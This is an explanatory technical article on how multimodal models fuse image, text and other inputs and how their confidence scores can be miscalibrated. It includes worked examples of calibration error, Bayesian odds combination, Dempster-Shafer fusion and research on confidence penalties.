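# Modality dominance and misplaced confidence in multimodal models

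## How multimodal models combine inputs and express confidence

A multimodal model is a machine-learning system that answers from more than one kind of input, or modality, such as images, text, audio or video. The most familiar example is the vision-language model, a language model that also takes images. Omni-modal models take video, audio and text together. Many multimodal models can also give a confidence, which is an estimate of the probability that an answer is right. Developers use it to decide which answers to accept and which cases to send to a person. This becomes unreliable when a model relies almost entirely on one modality, because its confidence can stay high even though it has barely used the others.

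*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight systems on questions such as "Is pneumothorax present in this chest X-ray?" and asked most of them for a one-word answer. LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, said Yes every time it answered, whichever patient's X-ray it received. MedGemma-27B-text received only the question, with no X-ray, and answered Yes to 92.6% of the questions about whether a finding was present. It scored 91.8% on 452 cases in which the finding was always present, but only 46.4% on 1,400 cases with a more even mix of right answers, where always answering No would have scored 53.6%. Naming a disease in the question seems to be enough to produce a Yes, even when the image shows no sign of it. The systems' confidence was little help in spotting errors, since their average confidence on wrong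 answers ranged from 80.7% to 98.0%.

### Two ways to combine inputs

Fusion is how a model combines several modalities into one prediction. Usually, a classifier has a separate branch for each modality, and the designer chooses where the branches merge before the final prediction.

The image-only system that Lotfinia and colleagues used for comparison has a single branch. An encoder (a network that turns raw input into a list of numbers) reduces the X-ray to 768 numbers, called features. A small statistical model then turns the features into a probability for each finding. A designer could make this system multimodal by adding a second branch that reads, for example, the referral note.

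One way to combine inputs is to merge the outputs of separate branches. Suppose the image branch puts the probability of pneumonia at 0.30 and the text branch puts it at 0.90. A plain average gives 0.60, but giving the text branch 80% of the weight raises the result to 0.78 from the same outputs. This kind of merging is older than today's chatbots. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) mentions speech recognisers that combine a network's output with a language model, and object detectors that add camera information.

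The other option is to merge the features by joining the two lists of numbers before either branch has reached an answer. A final layer learns from the joined list and can pick up combinations that neither branch could use alone, such as a faint shadow that matters only when the note mentions a fever. However, training sets the weights, and the design doesn't prevent the weights on the image features from ending up close to zero.

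*Instinct vs. Reflection* (Dang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design of a vision-language model as a vision encoder joined to a language model by a lightweight bridge. The encoder turns the image into a series of feature vectors. The bridge converts these into the format the language model uses for tokens, the word fragments it takes in and produces. Image and word tokens then form one sequence, and the model predicts the next token from all of it. Models that accept sound can treat audio the same way.

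No single weight in these models shows how much the image affected the output, and neither does the number of image tokens. In the X-ray study, a small image added 66 tokens to the prompt for Qwen3-VL-32B, which used the image, and 578 for LLaVA-Med-7B, which ignored it.

These models also tend to start out as text models. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) describes how developers of robot controllers typically start with a vision-language model, itself built from a pretrained language model, and train it to output motor commands. Such a system has already learned a great deal about which words tend to follow which before it is trained on any images.

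### Where the confidence comes from

For a classifier the usual source is the probability of the top class. The network produces a raw score $z_k$ for each possible answer $k$, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The largest $p_k$ is the confidence.

Token probabilities provide something similar for language models. When the answer is one letter from a multiple-choice list, Dang and colleagues apply softmax to the scores of the option letters and use the highest resulting probability. Longer answers require combining the probabilities of several tokens. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses their geometric mean, while *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) uses their ordinary mean. For a two-token answer with probabilities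 0.9 and 0.4, the geometric mean is 0.60 and the ordinary mean is 0.65.

Researchers can also ask the model how confident it is, which gives verbalized confidence. The chest X-ray benchmark *HalluCXR* (2026) ends every prompt with "State your confidence (0–100%)". *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) has Qwen3-VL describe the image, answer, and then give a confidence score from 0 to 10. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) shows the model its finished answer and has it rate its confidence in that answer from 0 to 100. The same paper also uses a hybrid method called P(True), in which the model judges whether its proposed answer is true or false, and the confidence is the probability it assigns to the token for "True".

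Confidence can also be measured by asking the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its sampling, and checking how often the answers agree. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) defines confidence as the share of samples that give the most common answer, so seven Yes answers out of ten give a confidence of 0.7. This method needs neither access to probabilities nor a self-rating, but it takes ten runs where the other methods need one or two. It also measures how stable the answer is, so a model that says Yes to every X-ray would presumably get a confidence of 1.0 even when Yes is wrong.

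A token probability of 0.9, a stated confidence of 90 and nine matching samples out of ten are three different measurements, even though all of them look like 90%. When models state their confidence as a number, they use very little of the scale. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested six language models on text questions and found that each model's three most common numbers made up 78.2% to 92.1% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68.4% of questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 gave 95 most often and was right on 85% of those questions. Replacing the 0 to 100 scale with one from 0 to 20 made the numbers somewhat more informative for every model, which suggests that a habit of choosing round numbers accounts for a good part of the stated figure.

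Token probability depends on the text that comes before the answer. Kim and Kang held each answer fixed and changed only that text. The average score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. A cut-off of 0.5 would probably reject most answers in the first setting and accept most in the second, so I would treat any confidence threshold reported without its prompt as nearly meaningless.

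### Calibration and ranking

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. In the standard example from Guo and colleagues, about 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct. Their 2017 paper made calibration a prominent subject in deep learning by showing that newer networks were worse calibrated than older ones. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, the average confidence of a small 1998-style network closely matched its accuracy, while that of a 110-layer network was well above its accuracy. They suggest, plausibly, that this happens because a large network that already classifies nearly all its training images correctly can still lower its training loss by raising its confidence.

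The usual summary figure is expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\lvert \mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m \rvert$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in bin $m$ and $n$ is the total. Ten invented answers are enough to work through it.

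| Answer | Confidence | Result | Bin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.98 | right | 0.9–1.0 |
| 2 | 0.96 | right | 0.9–1.0 |
| 3 | 0.94 | wrong | 0.9–1.0 |
| 4 | 0.92 | right | 0.9–1.0 |
| 5 | 0.78 | right | 0.7–0.8 |
| 6 | 0.76 | wrong | 0.7–0.8 |
| 7 | 0.74 | right | 0.7–0.8 |
| 8 | 0.72 | wrong | 0.7–0.8 |
| 9 | 0.58 | right | 0.5–0.6 |
| 10 | 0.52 | wrong | 0.5–0.6 |

Average confidence is 0.95 in the top bin, 0.75 in the middle bin and 0.55 in the bottom bin, while accuracy is 0.75, 0.50 and 0.50, so the gaps are 0.20, 0.25 and 0.05. Weighting the gaps by bin size gives an ECE of 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.19. Lotfinia and colleagues measured an ECE between 0.254 and 0.505 for the language systems on their X-ray questions, and 0.139 for the image-only classifier.

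AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so it depends only on the order of the confidence values, not their size. The table has six right answers and four wrong ones, which makes 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 17/24, or about 0.71. On this scale, 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than a coin flip.

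ECE and AUROC can disagree completely. If every confidence in the table were 0.60, the ECE would be zero because six of the ten answers are right, but the AUROC would be 0.5 because nothing would separate right answers from wrong ones. Ferdous found nearly this pattern in Qwen2-VL-2B, a small vision-language model, when it answered questions about food photographs. On clean images, its stated confidence and its token probability both had low ECE, but the AUROC was 0.49 for stated confidence and 0.92 for token probability. These figures rest on a single wrong answer out of 100, so they deserve little weight alone. The gap was similar on images heavily blurred by resizing, where the model gave about eight wrong answers and the AUROCs were 0.50 and 0.95.

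Verbalized confidence is sometimes worse than token probability on both calibration (ECE) and discrimination (AUROC). For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MMBench, a general test of image understanding, Dang and colleagues report an ECE of 0.04 and an AUROC of 0.90 for token probability, compared with 0.38 and 0.46 for verbalized confidence. Part of the difference may come from their scoring rule, which assigned a confidence of 50 out of 100 whenever the model omitted the number or broke the format.

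Both measures need only two columns of the table, the confidence and the result. Neither column records which modality produced the answer, which limits what a monitor can learn from the measures.

### Answering only above a threshold

In selective prediction, a system answers when its confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise declines. The idea of a "reject option" goes back to the mid-twentieth century, and *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applied it to deep networks. The system's coverage is the share of cases it answers, and its selective risk is the error rate among those answers.

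With a threshold of 0.9, the system in the table answers four cases and gets one wrong, so coverage is 40% and risk is 25%. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 raises coverage to 80% and risk to 37.5%. Answering everything gives a risk of 40%. Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold produces the risk-coverage curve. As *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) sets out, users can either fix the highest risk they will accept and maximise coverage, or fix the coverage they need and minimise risk.

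Geifman and El-Yaniv point out that only the order of the confidences matters for this curve, so a badly calibrated score can still work well. On ImageNet, a large photograph-labelling test, they got 10% error at 60% coverage using the plain top-class probability. A more elaborate method, which reruns the network with parts randomly switched off, had more than 20% error at the same coverage. They also showed how to use labelled examples to choose a threshold that keeps the error rate below a chosen limit with high probability. That guarantee assumes that later cases come from the same source as the examples, which can easily stop being true if a camera breaks or the model is used in a new hospital.

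In a useful risk-coverage curve, risk is low when the system answers only its most confident cases and rises as coverage grows. Dang and colleagues drew such curves for GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, using its stated confidence. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, risk stayed below 0.1 even at full coverage. On MMMU-Pro, a much harder exam-style test across many subjects, risk was about 0.81 at low coverage, fell to roughly 0.62 at moderate coverage and rose again to about 0.67 when the model answered everything. GPT-4o's most confident answers on MMMU-Pro were therefore wrong more often than its answers overall, so a strict confidence threshold would have left the user with fewer answers and a higher error rate.

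## How confidence should change when inputs agree, conflict or go missing

Calling a model's confidence misplaced requires some idea of what it should have been. Probability theory gives the exact value in the simplest case, where two independent inputs provide evidence about a question with two possible answers.

Say the answers are A and B, and both start out equally likely. Each input has a strength, which is how many times more often an input like this one turns up when A is right than when B is right. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by the strength of the text $t$ and the strength of the image $v$:

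$$\frac{P(A \mid t, v)}{P(B \mid t, v)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(t \mid A)}{P(t \mid B)} \times \frac{P(v \mid A)}{P(v \mid B)}$$

On its own, a text that favours A by 9 to 1 gives A a probability of 0.90. The image then determines whether and how that probability changes.

| Image | Strength for A | Combined odds | Probability of A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missing or uninformative | 1 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 0.90 |
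| Agrees | 9 to 1 | 81 to 1 | 0.988 |
| Opposes weakly | 1 to 3 | 3 to 1 | 0.75 |
| Opposes equally | 1 to 9 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| Opposes very strongly | 1 to 99 | 1 to 11 | 0.08 |

In the last row the answer changes to B, with a confidence of 0.92.

High confidence can be reasonable even when inputs conflict. If the text favours A by 99 to 1 and a blurry image favours B by 3 to 1, the combined odds are 33 to 1 for A, and the right confidence is 0.97. A model that follows the text here is relying on the better source. If a sharp image instead favoured B by 99 to 1, staying at 0.97 would be a mistake.

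Averaging the two branches, as in the pneumonia example earlier, gets some of these cases wrong. The average of 0.90 and 0.90 is 0.90, so agreement doesn't raise confidence. The average of 0.90 and an uninformative 0.50 is 0.70, so a blank image lowers confidence although it should have no effect. Averaging matches the odds calculation only when the two inputs are equally strong and opposed.

The strength of 1 to 1 for a missing image in the first row is correct only if the image is missing for a reason unrelated to the answer. If doctors skip the X-ray for patients who look well, a missing X-ray is mild evidence against pneumonia.

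Combining branches can also count the starting odds twice, because each branch of a classifier normally reports a probability that already includes them. Suppose 10% of patients have pneumonia, so the starting odds are 1 to 9, and the text and image branches each report 0.50. To raise the probability from 10% to 50%, each input must have had a strength of 9 to 1. The correct combined odds are 1/9 × 9 × 9, or 9 to 1, which is a probability of 0.90. Multiplying the two reported odds directly gives 1 to 1, or 0.50, because it includes the low starting odds twice.

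### When one input comes from another

The calculation also assumes that the inputs are independent once the right answer is known. Among patients who have pneumonia, for example, a misleading note should not make a misleading X-ray more likely.

Multiplying the odds from an X-ray and a doctor's note makes a system badly overconfident if the doctor wrote the note after reading a report on the same X-ray. The note favours pneumonia by 9 to 1 only because the X-ray does, so the two together still favour it by 9 to 1, a probability of 0.90. Multiplying the odds gives 81 to 1, or 0.988, which implies about one error in 82 such cases when the system makes one in ten.

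If only some notes copy the X-ray, agreement between the two sources is weaker evidence than if all the notes were independent, but stronger than if all were copied. Suppose each source is right 90% of the time, and half of the notes copy the X-ray while the other half are independent. Both sources then point to A in 85.5% of the cases where A is right (half of 90% plus half of 81%) and in 5.5% of the cases where B is right. The ratio is about 15.5 to 1, which gives a confidence of 0.94.

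Multimodal systems often use inputs that are derived from one another. A caption may come from the image it accompanies, and a transcript from the audio. Optical flow, which many video classifiers use as a second modality, is motion estimated from the video frames. Agreement between such inputs should raise confidence much less than agreement between separate sensors. The confidence numbers alone are not enough to distinguish the two cases.

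### The removal principle

Real classifiers rarely come with known strengths for each input, so researchers have looked for a standard that needs less information. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Calibrating Multimodal Learning*, proposed one: a trustworthy classifier should not become more confident when it loses a modality. If $S$ is a set of inputs and $T$ is a smaller set taken from it, then

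$$\mathrm{Conf}(T) \le \mathrm{Conf}(S)$$

where confidence is the probability of the top class, whichever class that is.

Their violation rate is the share of comparisons in which this fails. The procedure starts with every modality, removes one at random, compares the model's confidence before and after, and repeats until one modality is left. It doesn't require labelled data.

Ma and colleagues measured this rate for two classifiers built to cope with missing inputs. For CPM-Nets, which works from whatever inputs are present, the rate ranged from 2.83% to 44.39% across five datasets. For MIWAE, which fills in missing inputs before classifying, it ranged from 12.51% to 39.17%. They also tested MMTM, which combines colour and depth images of indoor scenes. MMTM cannot run with an input missing, so they approximated removal by corrupting the input, for example with strong noise. Its rates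 were 58.09% and 57.09% on two datasets.

These experiments use the word "modality" broadly. CPM-Nets did best on bird photographs paired with text descriptions, which are two modalities in the ordinary sense. It did worst on animal photographs, where the two "modalities" were features that two networks had extracted from the same picture. The face and handwriting datasets also used several sets of features from each image. The 44.39% figure is therefore weak evidence of how a model handles a picture and a separate text.

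To reduce violations, Ma and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss:

$$\max\bigl(0,\ \mathrm{Conf}(T) - \mathrm{Conf}(S)\bigr)$$

This hinge penalty is zero when confidence falls or stays level after a removal, and grows in proportion to any rise. A version tested without the zero floor, which penalised the plain difference, kept rewarding the model for lower confidence on partial inputs. This drove confidence on those inputs to extremely small values, even though one modality is sometimes enough for a confident right answer.

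The penalty lowered the violation rate in all twelve comparisons, but the size of the drop varied widely. The rate fell from 39.17% to 8.38% for MIWAE on a malware dataset, but only from 2.83% to 2.17% for CPM-Nets on the bird dataset. Because training targeted the violation rate directly, the changes in accuracy are more informative. When the first modality of the bird data was very noisy, the penalty raised the accuracy of CPM-Nets from 71.17% to 81.11%. On clean data, accuracy mostly rose by one or two percentage points, often within the spread between runs.

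The evidence that the penalty made confidence better at ranking answers is weaker. On one of the indoor-scene datasets, the area under the risk-coverage curve (lower is better) fell from 0.1810 to 0.1749, well outside the spread between runs. On the other dataset, the area also fell slightly, but a version of the measure that subtracts the part due to accuracy got slightly worse.

Ma and colleagues also found that the modality involved in the violations varied within a single dataset. Some samples gained confidence when the first input was removed, and others when the second was. Giving one modality a smaller fixed weight would therefore help some samples and hurt others.

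### Why a single case can break the rule

The argument for the removal principle comes from information theory. Extra input can never reduce the mutual information between the inputs and the answer, or equivalently, it can never increase the average uncertainty about the answer. This theorem is about an average over all possible cases, so it doesn't imply the removal principle, which applies the same requirement to each case separately.

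Suppose there are 100 cases in which the text and the image are independent and each is right 90% of the time.

| | Cases | Correct confidence | Combined answer is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs agree | 82 | 0.988 | 81 |
| Inputs conflict | 18 | 0.50 | 9 |

With the text alone, confidence is 0.90 in every case. Adding the image raises it in 82 cases and lowers it in 18. Average uncertainty, measured as entropy, falls from 0.47 to 0.26 bits, as the theorem requires, while average confidence and accuracy both stay at 0.90. The image helps by separating 82 nearly certain answers from 18 that are as likely to be wrong as right. A system that declined to answer when the inputs conflict would therefore make one error in 82 answers instead of ten in 100.

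This ideal system has a violation rate of 18%. When its inputs conflict, removing either one correctly raises its confidence from 0.50 to 0.90. With two answers, even starting odds and independent inputs, the combined confidence is always higher than that of either input when they favour the same answer and lower than that of the stronger input when they favour different ones, so a violation in this setting shows only that the inputs conflict.

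A violation rate is thus hard to interpret without knowing how often the inputs disagree. The 17.64% that Ma and colleagues measured for CPM-Nets on handwritten digits might be too high, too low or about right. A rate of zero doesn't guarantee a good model either, because a model that ignored the image completely would be equally confident with and without it, and so would never violate the principle.

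The hinge penalty applies to individual training cases. In the example, it is zero for the 82 agreements and 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 for each of the 18 conflicts, so the whole penalty falls on cases where the drop in confidence was correct. The model can reduce the penalty by raising its combined confidence in the conflicts, where it is right only half the time, or by lowering its confidence on the text alone. A text-only prediction cannot depend on the image, so its confidence would have to fall in all 100 cases, even though the text is right in 90 of them.

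The second route seems closer to what happened in practice. Ma and colleagues report that the penalty changed confidence on complete inputs by less than 0.1%, while confidence on partial inputs fell. They switch the penalty off when the model's answer from the complete input is wrong, to avoid encouraging confident errors. In the example, this would turn the penalty off for about half of the conflicts and leave it on for the other nine. They also apply the ordinary classification loss to the partial inputs, which counteracts excessive caution.

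The principle is still useful. A rise in confidence after removing an input points to a fault when that input agreed with the answer or had no relevant content. But the principle needs an exception for conflicting inputs, and the penalty does not include one.

### How Dempster-Shafer fusion handles conflict

Another line of research gives each branch a way to express that it has little evidence. A softmax classifier that reports 0.50 for each of two answers might have seen nothing useful, or it might have seen strong evidence for both. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Trusted Multi-View Classification with Dynamic Evidential Fusion*, separate the two situations using Dempster-Shafer theory, a framework for combining evidence that lets a source leave part of its belief unassigned. ("View" is this field's term for a modality or for one set of features.)

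In this system, the network for each view produces an amount of evidence $e_k$ for each of $K$ answers. The total strength is $S = \sum_k (e_k + 1)$, and the belief in answer $k$ is $b_k = e_k / S$. The uncertainty, $u = K / S$, is the part not assigned to any answer, so the beliefs and uncertainty add up to 1.

Suppose the text gives 8 units of evidence for A and none for B. Then $S$ is 10, the belief in A is 0.8 and the uncertainty is 0.2. The probability of A is $(e_A + 1)/S$, or 0.90, which matches the earlier example. Let the image be equally strong in favour of B. Dempster's rule multiplies every part of one opinion by every part of the other:

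| | Image: B (0.8) | Image: unassigned (0.2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text: A (0.8) | 0.64, contradiction | 0.16, goes to A |
| Text: unassigned (0.2) | 0.16, goes to B | 0.04, stays unassigned |

The rule then discards the contradictory 0.64 and divides the remaining values by 0.36 so that they add up to 1. This gives a belief of 0.444 in A and 0.444 in B, and an uncertainty of 0.111.

The two sources contradict each other, yet combining them lowers the uncertainty from 0.2 to 0.111. Han and colleagues prove that adding any opinion, even a contradictory one, never raises the uncertainty, and they present this as an advantage of the method. Conflict does have some effect, since two agreeing sources of the same strength would have lowered the uncertainty to 0.04.

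The discarded conflict matters more when there is a third possible answer. Suppose the text assigns 0.90 to A and 0.09 to C, leaving 0.01 unassigned, and the image does the same but with B in place of A. The rule discards the contradictory products, which add up to 0.972, and rescales the remaining 0.028. The resulting belief is 0.32 in A, 0.32 in B and 0.35 in C, with an uncertainty of 0.004. C wins even though both inputs gave it only 0.09. That can be good reasoning if both inputs are sound, since each nearly rules out the other's top answer, but it is nonsense if one of them is broken, and the uncertainty figure doesn't show which is the case.

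A fair defence of the method is that its uncertainty measures how little evidence has come in, and two strong opposing sources supply plenty. The probabilities in the two-answer example are 0.50 each, the same as in the odds calculation, so checking the top probability would reveal the problem. Checking only the uncertainty would suggest that the second source had helped. Han and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which equal evidence for three answers gives a fairly low uncertainty although the classification is unresolved. To address this, they use a training term that discourages evidence for wrong answers, which may make such cases rarer but does not change the fusion rule.

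Fusion can also overstate confidence by counting the same evidence twice. An extended version of the system joins the features of all the original views into a "pseudo-view" and fuses it with the others as an additional opinion. This lets the network learn combinations of features, and it raised accuracy on a scene dataset from 67.74% to 71.61%. But the pseudo-view contains no new observations, and Dempster's rule treats it as an independent source, so uncertainty probably falls by more than the evidence justifies.

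### Rules that respond to disagreement

Xu, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Conflictive Multi-View Learning*, directly reject the property that Han and colleagues prove. They argue that uncertainty should increase when an unreliable or conflicting opinion joins, so their rule averages the evidence from the two views instead of accumulating it. The fused uncertainty is

$$u = \frac{2u_1u_2}{u_1+u_2}$$

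For the text and image above, this gives 0.2, so the contradiction no longer makes the system look better informed. However, the formula uses only the two uncertainties, so it also gives 0.2 when the sources agree. Fused uncertainty rises above that of the more certain view whenever the other view is less certain, whether or not the two conflict. Xu and colleagues define a separate measure of conflict, which is 0.51 in this example and would be zero if the sources agreed. They use it in training to push the branches towards agreement on normal cases, but it does not enter the formula for fused uncertainty.

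This insensitivity to agreement is the target of Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Conflict-aware Evidential Framework for Reliable Sleep Stage Classification*. Their system assigns each 30 seconds of sleep to a stage, using recordings of brain activity and eye movement. They point out that under the averaging rule, two views that give the same answer with uncertainties of 0.3 and 0.8 combine to 0.436, so a second opinion in agreement makes the system less sure. Their own rule blends two formulas according to the degree of conflict $C$:

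$$u = C\,\frac{2u_1u_2}{u_1+u_2} + (1-C)\,u_1u_2$$

The rule multiplies the uncertainties under full agreement ($C = 0$) and averages under complete conflict ($C = 1$). For the running example, where each branch alone has a confidence of 0.90 and an uncertainty of 0.20, the three rules give the following results.

| Rule | Confidence if they agree | Uncertainty if they agree | Confidence if they conflict | Uncertainty if they conflict |
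| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Han and colleagues | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| Xu and colleagues | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Tian and colleagues | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Multiplying odds | 0.988 | – | 0.50 | – |

In the conflict, all of the rules lower confidence to 0.50. They give different values for the separate uncertainty figure, but none raises it above 0.20. Under the rule from the sleep study, a conflicting view raises uncertainty only if it is less certain than the view it joins, and a more certain one can still lower it.

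Averaging seems better when the inputs are copies. Two identical opinions average to the same opinion, which is the right result if one came from the other. Xu and colleagues describe their rule as one for dependent opinions. The sleep system counts the evidence from each agreeing network in full, but its four networks read only two signals. One reads brain activity, one reads eye movement, and two read both. When the brain-activity network agrees with one that reads both signals, multiplying their uncertainties counts much of the same evidence twice.

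In the sleep experiments, the fusion rule had a modest effect on accuracy. On one dataset the complete system reached 88.9%, compared with 88.4% when Tian and colleagues substituted the rule from Xu and colleagues, and 87.4% with a simple average. But accuracy doesn't measure the quality of the uncertainty estimates. In one patient's recording, conflict between the networks was low during long stretches of a single sleep stage and rose at the transitions between stages, where a 30-second window can contain signs of both. Confidence should be low for such a window, even if every sensor is working perfectly.

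In *Robust Fuzzy Multi-view Learning under View Conflict*, Duan, Sun and colleagues (2026) go further and abandon the evidence total. They argue that methods built on it underestimate uncertainty under conflict, because the total ignores how the evidence is spread across the answers. Their measure is based on entropy, so it is highest when the answers score equally. If the text scores A and B at 0.9 and 0.1 and the image scores them at 0.1 and 0.9, each has an uncertainty of 0.47, and the fused result of 0.5 and 0.5 has an uncertainty of 1. Conflict therefore raises uncertainty, as Xu and colleagues asked. Agreement does not lower it, however, because the fusion step is a weighted average. If both inputs score A and B at 0.9 and 0.1, the fused uncertainty is still 0.47.

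The weights depend on how uncertain each view is and how much it conflicts with the others. This can work well with three or more views, where one outlier stands out against a majority. With two views, each conflicts equally with the other, so the conflict score cannot favour either. The experiments don't test that situation, because Duan and colleagues created conflicts by altering all but two of the views in the affected cases, which would leave a dataset of paired images and texts unchanged. As the share of affected cases rose from zero to 60%, their system's accuracy on handwritten digits fell by 6.80 percentage points, compared with 10.08 to 15.98 for five other methods they single out. This is good evidence that the system is robust with many views, but little evidence of how it would handle a picture that contradicts a caption.

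### Deciding which input to believe

When there are only two inputs and they conflict, deciding between them takes some outside knowledge of how reliable each one is in that case. The odds calculation can include this. Suppose one image in ten belongs to the wrong patient, and a wrong image is equally likely to favour A or B. An image that appears to favour B by 9 to 1 then favours B by only about 6 to 1. If the text favours A by 9 to 1, the combined confidence in A is 0.59, compared with 0.50 if mix-ups are ignored. The conflict also raises the chance that the image belongs to the wrong patient from 10% to about 24%.

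An input's reliability often changes from case to case. Tenali, Sidheekh and colleagues (2026) give the example of a camera that works well in daylight and badly in a dark tunnel, in *Context-specific Credibility-aware Multimodal Fusion with Conditional Probabilistic Circuits*. A system with one fixed weight for the camera has no principled way to settle a conflict between two confident sources. Their system infers the context from the inputs and changes the fusion weights for each case. They report that when noise is high, its accuracy is up to 29% better than that of systems with fixed reliability.

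Some of that gain might come from the test design. Tenali and colleagues created conflicts by choosing which modalities to corrupt based on the right answer, and their system also receives a description of the corruption. That description could therefore help reveal the answer, much as a missing X-ray suggests a patient is healthy when doctors order X-rays only for patients who look ill.

They measure the "credibility" of an input by how far the final probabilities shift when the system removes it, which is a measure of influence. In the two-answer example, removing an opposing image moves the probability of A from 0.50 to 0.90, and removing an equally strong agreeing image moves it from 0.988 to 0.90. By their formula, the opposing image scores nearly eight times as high as the agreeing one, although the two are equally trustworthy. The next section covers how to measure the weights that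 models actually give to image and text.

### Confidence degradation as a sign of failure

If a drop in confidence after fusion usually means conflict, such drops should be more common among wrong answers. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection*, tested this on four datasets of video clips of human actions, one of which also includes animals and cartoon characters. Each system had a video branch, an optical flow branch and a classifier that combined their features. Each branch also had its own classifier, so it could give a separate answer and confidence.

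They call it confidence degradation when the fused confidence is lower than that of at least one branch. On all four datasets, it was more common among wrong answers than right ones, by 22.0% to 52.4%. They suggest that wrong answers often come from clips with ambiguous or conflicting signals, as the odds calculation would predict. The pattern appeared even though these branches are far from independent, since optical flow comes from the video itself.

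A rough calculation suggests how useful degradation could be as a warning. On HMDB51, a collection of clips from films and YouTube, the ordinary fused system was right 86.2% of the time, and degradation was 32.4% more common among errors. If that figure means percentage points, and if degradation affects 20% of right answers (a number chosen only for illustration), then it affects 52.4% of wrong ones. About 30% of the answers flagged for degradation would be wrong, compared with 9% of the rest. That would be good enough to choose cases for human review, but a system that rejected every flagged answer would discard more than two right answers for each error it caught.

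Liu and colleagues take a different course and train the model to avoid degradation. For two branches with confidences $c_1$ and $c_2$ and a fused confidence $c$, the penalty is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[\max(0,\,c_1 - c) + \max(0,\,c_2 - c)\bigr]$$

This is nearly the same hinge that Ma and colleagues use, except that it compares the fused classifier with separate single-modality classifiers instead of running one model on fewer inputs. Liu and colleagues also justify it with the same unsupported step. They prove that extra modalities cannot increase average uncertainty, and conclude that a drop in confidence on an individual sample is theoretically inconsistent. Yet their own measurements show that predictions on these samples are more often wrong, so a user would want lower confidence in them.

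The penalty lowered average fused confidence on wrong answers on every dataset, from 0.80 to 0.63 on HMDB51 and by 0.04 to 0.12 on the other three. This eases the concern that such a penalty would inflate confidence on errors. On right answers, average fused confidence rose by 0.01 or 0.02. Liu and colleagues explain that the ordinary classification loss stops fused confidence from rising on errors, so the easier way to reduce the penalty is to make the overconfident branch less confident. Their measurements support this, since both the video and optical flow branches became less confident on wrong answers.

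To teach caution about conflict directly, the complete method also swaps blocks of features between the two modalities and trains the model to be less confident on these scrambled samples. On HMDB51, the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 88.28% with ordinary training, 90.32% with the penalty alone, 90.55% with the swapping alone and 92.02% with both. At a threshold that accepted 95% of right answers, the share of wrong answers also accepted fell from 52.07% with ordinary training to 41.96% with both. These improvements are a reason not to dismiss the penalty for its weak theory.

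These results leave open whether degradation is more useful as a warning or should be trained away. Liu and colleagues score their systems by the fused confidence and do not test whether the gap between branch and fused confidence could warn of errors. A direct test would measure, before and after training, whether using the gap alongside the fused confidence predicts errors better than the fused confidence alone. If it does not, training the gap away loses no useful information. If it does, the penalty may be erasing useful information, because it shrinks the gap by making the branches less confident.

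Until someone runs that test, it makes sense to record the branches' answers as well as their confidence. Suppose the text branch gives A at 0.95, the image branch gives B at 0.80, and the fused system gives A at 0.95. The fused confidence is not below that of either branch, so there is no degradation and the penalty is zero. But if the two inputs are independent and the figures are calibrated, odds of 19 to 1 for A combine with odds of 4 to 1 for B, and the right confidence in A is only about 0.83. The fused system has followed the text branch and kept its full confidence, which a check of whether the branches give the same answer would catch. The check does not settle what the system should do next, including whether it should answer at all.

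Most vision-language models have no separate image and text branches to compare. A monitor could run the model again without the image, but this would show only which answer the text supports, not which answer the image alone would support. If the two runs agree, the image may have supported the same answer as the text, or the model may not have used the image at all.

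## What modality dominance is and how it is measured

Modality dominance means that one modality influences a model's answer more than its evidence warrants. Demonstrating it requires measuring both the weight the model gave an input and the weight it should have given. Most experiments measure only the weight it gave.

Both figures are easiest to see when the answer is a number. Suppose an image and a sentence each indicate where a marker sits on a scale from 0 to 1, and the model's answer falls between the two values. The weight on the image, $w$, is how far the answer has moved from the text value towards the image value:

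$$\text{answer} = w \times \text{image value} + (1-w) \times \text{text value}$$

If the two sources have independent, bell-shaped errors, the weight with the smallest average squared error is

$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_v^2+\sigma_t^2}$$

where $\sigma_v$ is the model's typical error when it has only the image, and $\sigma_t$ its typical error when it has only the text. With an image error of 0.02 and a text error of 0.06, the image should get a weight of 0.90, so a model that gives it 0.30 is letting the text dominate. If blur raises the image error to 0.18, the right weight falls to 0.10, and the same 0.30 now gives the image too much.

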